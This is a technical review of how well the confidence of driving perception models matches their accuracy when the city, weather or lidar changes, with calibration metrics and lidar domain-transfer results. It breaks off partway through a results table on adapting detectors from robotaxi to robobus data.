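# Calibration and Confident Errors of Driving Models in New Places, Weather and Sensor Setups

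## What calibration means for a driving model, and what can shift

An automated vehicle uses machine-learned models to detect other road users and predict where they will move. The models use camera images or data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing laser pulses. They attach a confidence to almost every output, which is the estimated probability that the output is right. Other driving software uses this number. For example, a tracking program may discard a possible pedestrian with a confidence of 0.2 and keep one with a confidence of 0.8. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake if its camera network cannot confidently tell whether something blocks the road.

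Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives a set of outputs a confidence of 0.8, 80% of them are right. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and a confident error is a wrong output with high confidence.

Engineers usually check a model on data that resemble its training data, but on the road it may run in another city, in fog or darkness, or with a lidar that has fewer beams. Researchers call the training data the source data and the data they use or test the model on the target data. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Accuracy usually falls under such a shift, but that alone does not show that the model is overconfident, because a model whose confidence fell in step with its accuracy would still be calibrated. Showing overconfidence requires comparing the model's confidence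 with outcomes on the target data.

### Detection, segmentation and forecasting

A detector outputs a list of objects. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) represents each object as a box, a class label and a confidence score. The box may lie flat in an image or stand in three-dimensional space around the vehicle. Predicted boxes almost never match the true ones exactly, so a tester needs a rule for which boxes count as correct. The common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover. It accepts a box if the class is right and the IoU is above some threshold, often 0.5. The usual accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), summarises how many false detections a detector produces as it reports more of the real objects, averaged over classes.

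A segmentation model assigns every pixel of an image a class, such as road, person or sky, and a confidence in that class. Checking calibration is simpler here because each pixel has one true label, and data are plentiful. An image from Cityscapes, a dataset of European streets, has about two million pixels. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* that 20,000 pixels per image were enough to estimate calibration error. But neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, so millions of pixels amount to far fewer independent trials.

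A motion forecaster takes the recent tracks of road users, usually with a map, and outputs several candidate paths for the next few seconds, each with a probability. The usual accuracy score is displacement error, the distance between a predicted path and the path actually driven, either averaged over the forecast or measured at its end. Calibration is harder to define for a path than for a pixel label, because a tester must first decide how close a road user must come to a path to count as taking it. The tester can then check whether road users took the paths with probability 0.6 in 60% of cases.

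### Reading a reliability diagram

To check calibration, a tester sorts a model's outputs into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and computes each bin's average confidence and the share of its outputs that were correct. A reliability diagram plots that share against confidence, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. As *Can We Trust You?* (2019) explains for a driving detector, a curve below the diagonal means overconfidence and a curve above it means underconfidence.

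Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for a five-layer network designed in 1998 and a 110-layer network designed in 2016, both trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's results stayed near the diagonal, while the newer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. According to Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, the paper by Guo and colleagues started the current interest in calibration, although research on calibration is much older than machine learning.

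The diagram does not show how many outputs each bin holds, which is a drawback when comparing two cities. A point far below the diagonal may represent half of all detections or only a dozen.

### Calibration error for classifiers and for detectors

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number. With $n$ outputs in $M$ bins, where $B_m$ is the set of outputs in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

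Here acc is the fraction of outputs in the bin that are correct, and conf is the average confidence of all outputs in the bin. ECE is the average absolute difference between acc and conf across bins, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. For the two networks above, ECE was 4.85% and 16.53%.

Accuracy has no clear meaning for a detector, because nobody can count the places where it rightly reported nothing. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, therefore put precision in its place, the share of reported detections that are right. Of 100 detections at 0.9, 90 should match a real object. Their detection expected calibration error, D-ECE, is

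$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The commonly used version of D-ECE sorts detections by confidence alone, but the full version also sorts them by the position and size of the box. By sorting on position, Küppers and colleagues found that calibration error on everyday photographs grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road first appears.

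D-ECE has two limits that matter for driving. It leaves out objects the detector misses, because they have no confidence score, so a detector that overlooks half the pedestrians in fog can still have a D-ECE of zero. It also depends on the confidence cut-off below which the tester discards detections. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) compared five detectors in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, and the one with the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 had the best at 0.7.

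D-ECE also treats a barely acceptable box and a perfect one alike. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, argued that confidence should reflect the placement of the box as well as its class, and introduced the localisation-aware expected calibration error, LaECE. In the form that Kuzucu and colleagues give, for $K$ classes,

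$$\text{LaECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m^c|}{n^c}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(B_m^c)\times\overline{\text{IoU}}(B_m^c) - \text{conf}(B_m^c)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m^c$ holds the detections of class $c$ in bin $m$, $n^c$ is the number of detections of that class, and $\overline{\text{IoU}}$ is the average overlap of the right detections. Suppose a detector for one class gives 0.9 to everything, 90% of its detections are right, and their average overlap is 0.8. Its D-ECE is 0, but the target for LaECE is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so its LaECE is 0.18. A D-ECE from one study and a LaECE from another therefore do not belong on the same scale.

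*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) scores the placement of three-dimensional boxes by distance instead of overlap. The score falls from 1, when the predicted and true centres coincide, to 0, when they are two metres apart. A car whose predicted centre is half a metre off scores 0.75.

Some detectors also output an uncertainty for each coordinate of a box. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. A detector's 90% intervals should contain the true coordinate 90% of the time, and if they do so less often, the detector is overconfident about position.

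### A worked example, and the missing sign

A detector might output 1,000 detections in its home city, all with confidence 0.9, of which 900 are right. Its precision is also 0.9, so the gap between the two is 0 and D-ECE is 0. In a new city it again outputs 1,000 detections at 0.9, but 700 are right. Precision has fallen to 0.7 and confidence is still 0.9, so the gap and D-ECE are both 0.2. The detector is now overconfident, and 300 of its detections are confident errors.

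Another detector might give a confidence of 0.6 to each of its 1,000 detections and be right on 800. Its D-ECE is also 0.2, but it is underconfident. Because the formula uses an absolute value, both detectors get the same score. If a study reports only that ECE rose after a shift, readers can tell that calibration got worse, but not whether the model became overconfident or underconfident.

Keeping the sign of the gap solves this. If the gap is confidence minus precision, the two detectors have gaps of +0.2 and −0.2. Lane and *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) both describe a signed calibration error that subtracts the other way round, so a negative value means overconfidence. In a signed average, however, opposite errors cancel. If 500 detections at 0.9 are right 70% of the time and 500 at 0.6 are right 80% of the time, the signed average is 0 and D-ECE is 0.2. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* therefore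 always reports both the signed and unsigned errors. *V-ECE* (2026) instead splits the total error into overconfident and underconfident parts, here 0.1 each. A reliability diagram shows the same information visually.

Comparing ECE across test sets of different sizes can also be misleading. Lane notes that for a model with fixed calibration, measured ECE falls as the test set grows. A small set of foggy images can therefore give a higher ECE than a large set of clear ones, even if the model is equally well calibrated on both.

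Many studies report the Brier score or the negative log-likelihood instead of ECE or alongside it. The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Negative log-likelihood averages the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a few extremely confident errors, or a few wrong labels in the test data, can dominate the average.

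Both scores mix accuracy with calibration, so a worse Brier score in a new city is by itself weak evidence of overconfidence. In the worked example, the Brier score rises from 0.09 in the home city to 0.25 in the new one. If the detector had lowered its confidence to 0.7 in the new city, it would have been calibrated again, but the score would still have been 0.21. Overconfidence therefore accounts for 0.04 of the 0.16 rise, and the rest comes from being wrong more often. Negative log-likelihood rises from 0.33 to 0.76, with about 0.15 of the rise due to overconfidence.

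### Accuracy, calibration and the ranking of errors

A model can stay accurate under shift, be calibrated, or give its errors lower confidence than its correct outputs, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. A detector that gave every detection in the new city a confidence of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated there, but its confidence would not help identify the 300 errors. A detector that gave 0.99 to every correct detection and 0.95 to every wrong one would rank all the errors below the correct detections, but it would be badly overconfident.

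A detector's mean average precision (mAP) depends only on the order of its confidence scores. Squaring every score changes 0.9 to 0.81 and 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves mAP unchanged, as long as the same detections are kept. mAP values therefore can't show how well calibrated a detector is, even when they fall sharply from one city to the next.

Ranking needs a separate measure. De Jorge and colleagues sort outputs from least to most confident and compare this order with an ideal one in which all errors come first. Their score is 100% for the ideal order and 0 for a random one. The Shifts benchmark uses retention curves for a similar purpose in motion forecasting. Better accuracy under shift does not always bring better calibration. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues, newer segmentation models kept much more of their accuracy under shift than older ones but were not significantly better calibrated.

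### Noise in the world and lack of knowledge

A model can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that no amount of training data can remove. For example, a distant pedestrian may return only three lidar points, or a car waiting at a junction may turn left or right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A detector trained only on German streets has little basis for classifying an auto-rickshaw, and training it on examples of auto-rickshaws would fix that. Lane describes a matching division of a model's total loss into a part due to the model not being optimal and a part that even the best possible model would incur.

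A new city mostly adds epistemic uncertainty. Fog adds both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, since it removes information from the sensor data and makes the data look unlike the training data. An ordinary network's confidence is a single number that does not separate the two, and ordinary training does not ensure that it falls on unfamiliar inputs.

### Methods for better confidences

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a trained model's scores without changing the model, using a small function fitted on labelled data held out from training. The simplest form, temperature scaling, divides the network's logits (the raw scores it turns into probabilities) by one fitted number $T$. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, but the predicted class never changes. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. In the worked example,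 a $T$ of about 2.6 would turn 0.9 into 0.7, which would correct the detector's confidence in the new city but make it underconfident in the home city.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and converts the logit $z$ into the probability $\sigma(az+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It can therefore shift all scores up or down as well as stretch them.

Isotonic regression maps old confidences to new ones with a step function that never decreases, so a detection with a higher score never ends up below one with a lower score. Because it doesn't assume a particular formula for the mapping, it is more flexible than methods that do, but it also needs more data.

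All three methods assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. Kuzucu and colleagues measured what happens when they do not. Their detector, trained on the photograph collection COCO, had a D-ECE of 12.8% on COCO images. Isotonic regression fitted on COCO reduced this to 1.3%, but fitting it on Objects365, a different collection, gave 14.2%, worse than no correction. Average precision was 44.1 in every case. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, points out that a team adapting a model to a new domain often lacks the labelled target data needed to fit the correction there.

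Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are meant to measure uncertainty from lack of knowledge more directly. For a deep ensemble, engineers train several copies of a network from different random starts and average their outputs. Because the copies learn from the same data, they tend to agree on inputs similar to it. Where they disagree, the data probably did not determine the answer. An ensemble needs several times the computation of a single network, both in training and in the vehicle.

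Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during use, so the network gives a slightly different answer each time it processes the same input, and the spread of those answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. Neither method uses labels from the new city, and neither guarantees that the model's confidence will match how often it is right there.

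### What can shift, and the datasets

Deshmukh and colleagues sort the causes of shift by what changes. Weather, light or a different sensor may change how the inputs look, while the objects and their meaning stay the same. Object classes may become more or less frequent, as when one city has more pedestrians than another. The context may differ in street layout, traffic density or the usual size of objects in view. Annotators may also have followed different rules, for example by drawing tighter boxes.

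Differences in labelling rules between datasets can inflate a detector's measured overconfidence. If the target labels have tighter boxes than the source labels, some detections will miss the IoU threshold and count as errors even though the detector found the object.

The following datasets supply most of the evidence on driving models.

| Dataset | Place | Sensors | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
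| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | Stereo cameras, one 64-beam lidar | Daytime, mostly dry |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | Six cameras, one 32-beam lidar, five radars | Day and night, some rain |
| Waymo Open Dataset | San Francisco, Phoenix and other US cities | Five cameras, five lidars | Day, dusk and night, mostly dry |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | Nine cameras, two 32-beam lidars | Varied weather and light |
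| Cityscapes | 50 cities, nearly all in Germany | Stereo camera | Daytime, good weather |
| Foggy Cityscapes | As Cityscapes | As Cityscapes | Simulated fog added to the images |
| IDD | Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts | Front camera | Dense, mixed traffic |
| ACDC | Switzerland | Front camera | Fog, rain, snow and night |
| BDD (BDD100K) | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and other US regions | Dashboard camera | Day and night, varied weather |
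| GTA5 | Fictional city in a video game | Rendered images | Varied light and weather |
| SYNTHIA | Virtual city | Rendered images | Varied light, weather and season |

Some pairs of datasets isolate one change. Foggy Cityscapes has the same streets, camera and labels as Cityscapes, so any difference in calibration between them comes from the fog, though the fog is artificial. Other pairs, such as KITTI and nuScenes, differ in nearly everything, including country, lidar, traffic and labelling rules. Without further experiments, a gap between confidence and precision on such a pair cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

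## Lidar car detectors trained in Germany and tested in the United States

Many differences between KITTI and the American driving datasets could lower a detector's score. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) concluded that most of the drop came from differences in car size. Later work builds on the paper's experiments, and researchers still use one of its corrections as a baseline, but its scores are dated because detectors have changed a great deal since 2020. The scores are average precision for cars, which doesn't measure whether a detector's confidences are too high.

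### Five datasets in one format

Wang and colleagues used KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo and two more American datasets. Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2, was recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh, and Lyft Level 5 in Palo Alto. They converted all five to KITTI's format, kept only objects within 70 metres that the front camera could see, and mapped each dataset's categories onto a common car class. KITTI's easy, moderate and hard grades depend partly on a car's height in pixels, which varies with the camera, so they used distance instead of pixel height. Easy cars are unobstructed and within 30 metres. The moderate group also includes partly hidden cars and extends to 70 metres.

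They trained two lidar detectors on each of the five datasets and tested every version on all five. PointRCNN works on the individual lidar points, while PIXOR first sorts the points into a grid. A detection counted as correct if its IoU with a real car exceeded 0.7. The table gives PointRCNN's average precision for three-dimensional boxes on cars of moderate difficulty.

| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
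|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | 44.2 | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | 65.5 | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | 67.9 |

On moderate cars in Waymo, the detector trained on Waymo scored 67.9 and the one trained on KITTI scored 12.3. On easy cars, they scored 85.3 and 11.9. The gap on moderate cars was smaller, 85.9 against 43.9, when only the outline of the box seen from above had to match. Scores fell much less when detectors moved between Lyft and Waymo than when they moved between either of those and KITTI. Scores on nuScenes were low even for the detector trained on it, probably because its 32-beam lidar returns few points from distant cars.

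### Finding a car and sizing its box

At an IoU threshold of 0.7, a detector can fail by missing a car or by drawing an inaccurate box around it. To tell these errors apart, Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold when testing on KITTI. Scores rose immediately and levelled off below about 0.4, where the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, which showed that they were finding the German cars but drawing the boxes badly.

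The next experiment tested whether wrong box sizes caused the low scores. Each detected box that overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2 was resized to the car's true dimensions, with its position and heading unchanged. The KITTI-trained detector's score on moderate-difficulty Waymo cars rose from 12.3 to 63.0, and the Waymo-trained detector's score on KITTI rose from 13.2 to 60.6. With the same correction, detectors trained and tested on the same dataset scored 74.4 on Waymo and 72.6 on KITTI, so a gap of about 12 points remained in each direction.

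The average car sizes show why the effect is so large. The average labelled car in KITTI is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high, and in Waymo it is 4.80 long, 2.11 wide and 1.79 high. Suppose a detector trained on KITTI finds an average Waymo car and draws an average KITTI box wholly inside the true one. The boxes then share the volume of the smaller box and together cover the volume of the larger, so

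$$\text{IoU} = \frac{3.89 \times 1.62 \times 1.53}{4.80 \times 2.11 \times 1.79} = \frac{9.64}{18.13} \approx 0.53.$$

No other placement of a box this size gives a higher value, so the detection passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.7, however well the detector locates the car. Seen from above, the overlap is 0.62, which is also below 0.7. An average Lyft box inside an average Waymo box has an IoU of 0.85, so a detection can still pass at 0.7 with small errors in position.

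Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong sizes to the fact that lidar pulses return only from the near side of a car. When a car is straight ahead, the lidar detects only its rear, so the detector has to estimate the car's length from the cars in its training data. Consistent with this explanation, the boxes that the Waymo detector drew on KITTI tended to be about as large as Waymo cars, although the German cars were smaller.

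Hidden sides are only part of the explanation. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, tested three other detectors, including one built on a transformer, and all three also lost much of their accuracy between datasets. The researchers also scored length, width and height separately, requiring an overlap of 0.85 in each. When they trained a detector called PV-RCNN on Waymo and tested it on KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, it scored 73.2 for height, 54.2 for length and only 13.3 for width. Width scored lowest even though it usually faces the sensor, which should make it easier to get right than length.

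The ratios of the average sizes predict that order. The average KITTI car is 0.855 times as tall as the average Waymo car, 0.81 times as long and 0.77 times as wide, so only the height ratio exceeds 0.85. The detector seems to have reproduced Waymo's proportions even on the sides of cars that the lidar could see. Zhang and colleagues attribute this more to overfitting to the training data than to missing points.

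Some of the difference in width may come from the labels. *MS3D++* (Tsai, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo's boxes include side mirrors, while those of KITTI, nuScenes and Lyft do not. Mirrors could explain why Waymo's boxes are wider than Lyft's, but not why Lyft's are about 0.3 metres wider than KITTI's. In sales figures collected by Wang and colleagues, cars sold in the United States were 0.75 metres longer than those sold in Germany but only 0.14 metres wider. The labelled cars in the American datasets were 0.78 metres longer than KITTI's and 0.37 metres wider. The difference in length therefore looks real, while much of the difference in width may come from labelling or from the age of KITTI's cars, which date from 2011 or earlier.

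The finding also depends somewhat on the detector. PointRCNN samples a fixed number of points from every scene, which evens out some of the differences between lidars. PIXOR does not do this, and when trained on Waymo it scored only 9.8 in bird's-eye view on easy KITTI cars. Resampling the points as PointRCNN does raised the score to 28.6, so both lidar density and car size mattered for PIXOR.

### Correcting the size

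Wang and colleagues tried three corrections. The first, output transformation, leaves the detector unchanged and adds the difference between the two datasets' average car sizes to every box it predicts. From KITTI to Waymo, each box grows by 0.91 metres in length, 0.49 in width and 0.26 in height. Adding the full difference often overshoots because the detector's boxes are already partway between the source size and the true size.

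Statistical normalization changes the training data instead:

1. Subtract the source dataset's average car dimensions from the target's.
2. Add the difference to every labelled car box in the source scenes.
3. Stretch or shrink the lidar points inside each box to fit its new size, and put them back in the scene.
4. Continue training the detector on the altered scenes.

The method needs the average size of the target cars but no labelled target scenes. The third correction, few-shot fine-tuning, continues training on ten labelled target scenes. The table gives PointRCNN's scores on cars of moderate difficulty, first for the box seen from above and then for the 3D box.

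| Correction | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 / 12.3 | 45.8 / 13.2 |
| Output transformation | 69.1 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 3.7 |
| Statistical normalization | 74.9 / 49.4 | 71.3 / 47.1 |
| Ten labelled target scenes | 75.9 / 55.3 | 66.8 / 51.8 |
| True sizes given | 79.4 / 63.0 | 73.7 / 60.6 |
| Trained on the target | 85.9 / 67.9 | 80.6 / 68.9 |

Fine-tuning a detector on ten labelled scenes from the new dataset worked slightly better than statistical normalization for three-dimensional boxes. Detectors trained on Lyft or Waymo and then fine-tuned on twenty KITTI scenes matched one trained from scratch on 500 KITTI scenes. Between American datasets, where cars differ less in size, statistical normalization helped little and sometimes hurt. It lowered the score from 13.7 to 11.5 for a detector trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes.

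A company entering a new country might have car sales figures but no labelled boxes from which to compute the average car size. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated statistical normalization with sales data. The score was 47.6 instead of 53.1 from KITTI to Lyft, and 22.9 instead of 49.4 from KITTI to Waymo. They describe the results as slightly worse, which is fair for Lyft, but the Waymo result loses most of the gain from normalization. Sales data may have worked so much less well for Waymo because they contain no information about how annotators draw boxes.

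Random object scaling, introduced later with the self-training method ST3D, needs no information about the target. It enlarges or shrinks the training objects and their points by random factors, so the detector cannot rely on one typical size. *CornerPoint3D* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with statistical normalization on CenterPoint, a newer detector. When the detector was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, random scaling raised the score on cars of moderate difficulty from 13.1 to 44.2, and statistical normalization, which uses the target's average car size, raised it to 56.7. From nuScenes to KITTI, random scaling did slightly better, with 20.6 against 18.1. From Waymo to nuScenes, where car sizes differ little, random scaling lowered the score from 16.7 to 16.2.

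### Near corners and local shapes

IoU does not measure which side of a box is wrong. In the worked example, the small box has an IoU of 0.53 wherever it lies inside the large one. If the two boxes share a centre, the near end of the predicted box is 46 centimetres farther away than the real bumper, so the vehicle would overestimate its distance to the car ahead. If they share the nearest corner, both visible faces are in the right place. *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen* (2024) therefore proposed judging detectors in new places by how well they locate the surfaces nearest the sensor, because the vehicle could hit those.

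Zhang and colleagues built this idea into the detector. CenterPoint predicts the centre of each car, where the lidar never records points. CornerPoint3D predicts the nearest corner, where there are usually points, and works out the rest of the box from there. To test it, they add the distance between the true and predicted nearest corners to the distances of the two neighbouring predicted corners from the true near edges. If the total is $G$ metres, the score is $1/(1+G)$. A detection counts as correct if it scores above 0.7, which requires a total error under about 0.43 metres. In the worked example, the centred box scores 0.45 and fails, while the box that shares the nearest corner scores 1.

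When trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI, CornerPoint3D had higher average precision than CenterPoint, both under this near-surface test (12.9 against 5.8) and under the ordinary one (12.5 against 8.3). When trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, it scored higher on the near-surface test (11.6 against 9.5) but lower on the ordinary one (8.4 against 13.1). When trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, it scored lower on both. CornerPoint3D did best with random object scaling and a second stage that refines the near surfaces. With these additions, it scored 41.9 on whole boxes and 35.4 on near surfaces when trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI, compared with 31.3 and 21.3 for CenterPoint with the same additions.

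Correcting the size of a box does not necessarily put its near side in the right place. When SECOND, another detector in the same tests, was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, random scaling raised its ordinary average precision from 9.3 to 38.3, but its near-surface score only from 10.9 to 12.6.

Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, changed what the detector receives as input. Most lidar detectors take in each point's coordinates relative to the vehicle, and can therefore learn where objects tend to be in the training data instead of what they look like. GBlobs describes the shape of each small group of points. For $N$ points $p_i$ with mean $\mu$, it computes the covariance matrix

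$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\mu)(p_i-\mu)^{\top},$$

which records how far the points spread in each direction and how the spread is tilted. The detector receives this matrix and the group's mean in a local frame, without the absolute coordinates.

The change raised Voxel R-CNN's average precision for cars from 19.27 to 78.75 when the detector was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, and from 28.80 to 53.98 when it was trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI. These figures average over the easy, moderate and hard difficulty levels, so they are not comparable with the earlier tables. Malić and colleagues used no information about German car sizes and no random object scaling. Simpler local features also worked well. Using the offset of points within each group gave 74.60 from Waymo to KITTI.

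Wrong sizes still explain why the boxes failed in the 2020 experiment, but this result indicates that a detector trained only on American cars can size most German ones well enough if it uses local shape. Waymo's wider labels need not prevent this, because a box with the right length and height but Waymo's average width would have an IoU of 0.77 with the average KITTI car, which is enough to pass. The method needs dense data, however. From Waymo to nuScenes, it raised the score by less than one point, because 94% of the occupied cells in nuScenes hold only one or two lidar points, too few to describe a shape.

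*Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) describes a roadside detector trained on simulated scans. The detector treats trucks and pedestrians according to their size, and the paper cites the 2020 finding as a reason.

### Are these confident errors?

Whether a detection is a confident error depends on what the confidence is supposed to mean. Suppose the KITTI detector finds 100 average Waymo cars, gives each a confidence of 0.9 and draws an average KITTI box inside each true one. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, all 100 detections are right, so precision is 1, D-ECE is 0.1 and the detector is slightly underconfident. At 0.7, all 100 are wrong, so D-ECE is 0.9 and every detection is a confident error. LaECE with the 0.5 threshold is 0.37, the difference between the confidence of 0.9 and the average overlap of 0.53. The boxes would be perfect under the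 centre-distance score of Beemelmanns and colleagues if their centres were right.

The 0.9 score could be reliable enough for a tracking program that only needs to register whether a car is there, but not for a planning program that uses the edge of the box to set a stopping point.

Many detectors learn a confidence score meant to reflect how well the box fits. Tsai and colleagues state that the score no longer reflects fit reliably when the dataset changes, and that such a shift also causes more high-confidence false detections. But they compare detectors across datasets by average precision, which cannot show either effect. Literature searches found no study that measured how confident detectors are when they find a car but get its size wrong. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the calibration of three-dimensional detectors in 2026, but they tested simulated lidar and camera faults on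 nuScenes, not a change of country or car size.

In the 2020 results, detectors trained elsewhere matched the KITTI detector's average precision on KITTI at loose IoU thresholds. This is indirect evidence that they ranked real cars above false alarms about as well, but it does not show how high their confidences were. A direct test would compare the average confidence of detections on the target data with an IoU between 0.4 and 0.7 to that of well-fitted boxes on the source data. If the two were similar, the detector would be overconfident about the fit of its boxes.

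A deep ensemble might not expose the problem either. Its members would all learn car sizes from the same source data, so they could all predict nearly the same undersized box.

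## Lidar detectors moved to a sensor with different beams or mounting

A company can also move a detector to a different lidar without leaving its home city, for instance when it adds buses to a fleet of taxis. The cars around it are the same size as before, but the new lidar returns a different number of points from each one. Accuracy usually falls, and training on labelled data from the new sensor recovers much of the loss. Almost none of the studies measured the detectors' confidence.

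### How many points land on a car

A typical rotating lidar has a column of lasers that sweeps around the horizon several times a second. Each laser, or beam, points at a fixed vertical angle and traces a ring of points. How many rings cross a car depends on how many beams fall within the vertical angle that the car fills. For a lidar at height $h$ and a car of height $c$ at distance $d$, that angle is

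$$\theta = \arctan\frac{h}{d} - \arctan\frac{h-c}{d}.$$

If the beams are evenly spaced and $\Delta$ degrees apart, about $\theta/\Delta$ of them strike the car.

Seen from behind by a lidar 1.8 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres high and 1.8 metres wide spans 4.28° vertically at 20 metres and 1.72° at 50 metres. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that KITTI's 64 beams cover −23.6° to 3.2° and nuScenes' 32 beams cover −30° to 10°. If evenly spaced, the beams would be 0.43° apart in KITTI and 1.29° apart in nuScenes. The paper also reports an average of 1,863 points per beam for KITTI and 1,084 for nuScenes. Spreading those points evenly around the circle gives the following averages.

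| | 64 beams (KITTI) | 32 beams (nuScenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Beams on the car at 20 m | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| Beams on the car at 50 m | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Points on the car at 20 m | 270 | 50 |
| Points on the car at 50 m | 43 | 8 |

The 32-beam lidar has half as many beams as the KITTI lidar, but only a third as many hit a car at the same distance because it spreads them over a wider angle. A car 20 metres from the 32-beam lidar returns about as many points as a car 46 metres from the KITTI lidar.

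Many newer lidars concentrate their beams near the horizon. In *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026), Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues studied a 128-beam lidar with 104 of its beams between 3.81° above the horizon and 6.51° below it. A simulated version with evenly spaced beams put too many points on a car within 30 metres, and the number then dropped too quickly with distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, this version scored 0.267 for how well its point counts agreed with the real ones, compared with 0.709 for a simulation that used the lidar's true beam angles.

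Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, mounted four lidars in turn on the same roadside bracket and drove the same vehicles past them. Their 80-beam lidar concentrates its beams and puts 43 of them on a car at 20 metres. They calculate that 80 evenly spaced beams covering the same field of view would put only 14 there. The 128-beam lidar did about as well as the 80-beam one because its 48 extra beams point above the horizon.

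Mounting height matters mainly at close range. When Cui and colleagues raised the lidar mount from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, the number of points on distant cars barely changed. But for the 80-beam lidar, the number of beams hitting a car 7.5 metres away fell from 72 to 7, because the car now lay below the densest band of beams. For an evenly spaced 32-beam lidar, it fell only from 12 to 9.

Sparse scans limit even a detector trained on them. Cui and colleagues trained a separate CenterPoint detector for each lidar. With 32 beams, the average IoU of matched car boxes fell from 0.83 within 20 metres to 0.41 between 40 and 60 metres, while with 128 beams it stayed above 0.8. So when a detector moves to a sparser lidar, some of the drop in accuracy comes from missing information and would remain after retraining, and only the rest comes from the unfamiliar pattern of points.

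### From a taxi to a bus in Japan

Public datasets differ in location and labelling rules as well as in lidar, so comparing them cannot isolate the lidar's effect. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) reduced these differences in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* by recording data from two kinds of automated vehicle in the same region of Japan and labelling both sets under the same rules.

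The robotaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam lidars around it to cover blind spots. A single roof lidar would leave large blind spots beside and behind a tall, box-shaped bus, so the robobus has a mix of 40-beam lidars and 64-beam short-range lidars at its front, rear and front corners. Each vehicle merges the points from all its lidars into one scan. The robotaxi data contain about 21,000 scans and the robobus data about 13,000, with labels for cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians.

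The detector was CenterPoint throughout. Tanaka and colleagues adapted it in two steps:

1. Train one detector on the data from both vehicles.
2. Make a copy for each vehicle and continue training it on that vehicle's data alone, updating only the middle layers, which combine information across the scene. The layers that first encode the points and those that output the boxes stay fixed.

The table gives average precision on the robobus data, counting a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true one.

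| Training data | All classes | Car | Truck | Bus | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 53.1 | 72.0 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.9 | 65.0 |
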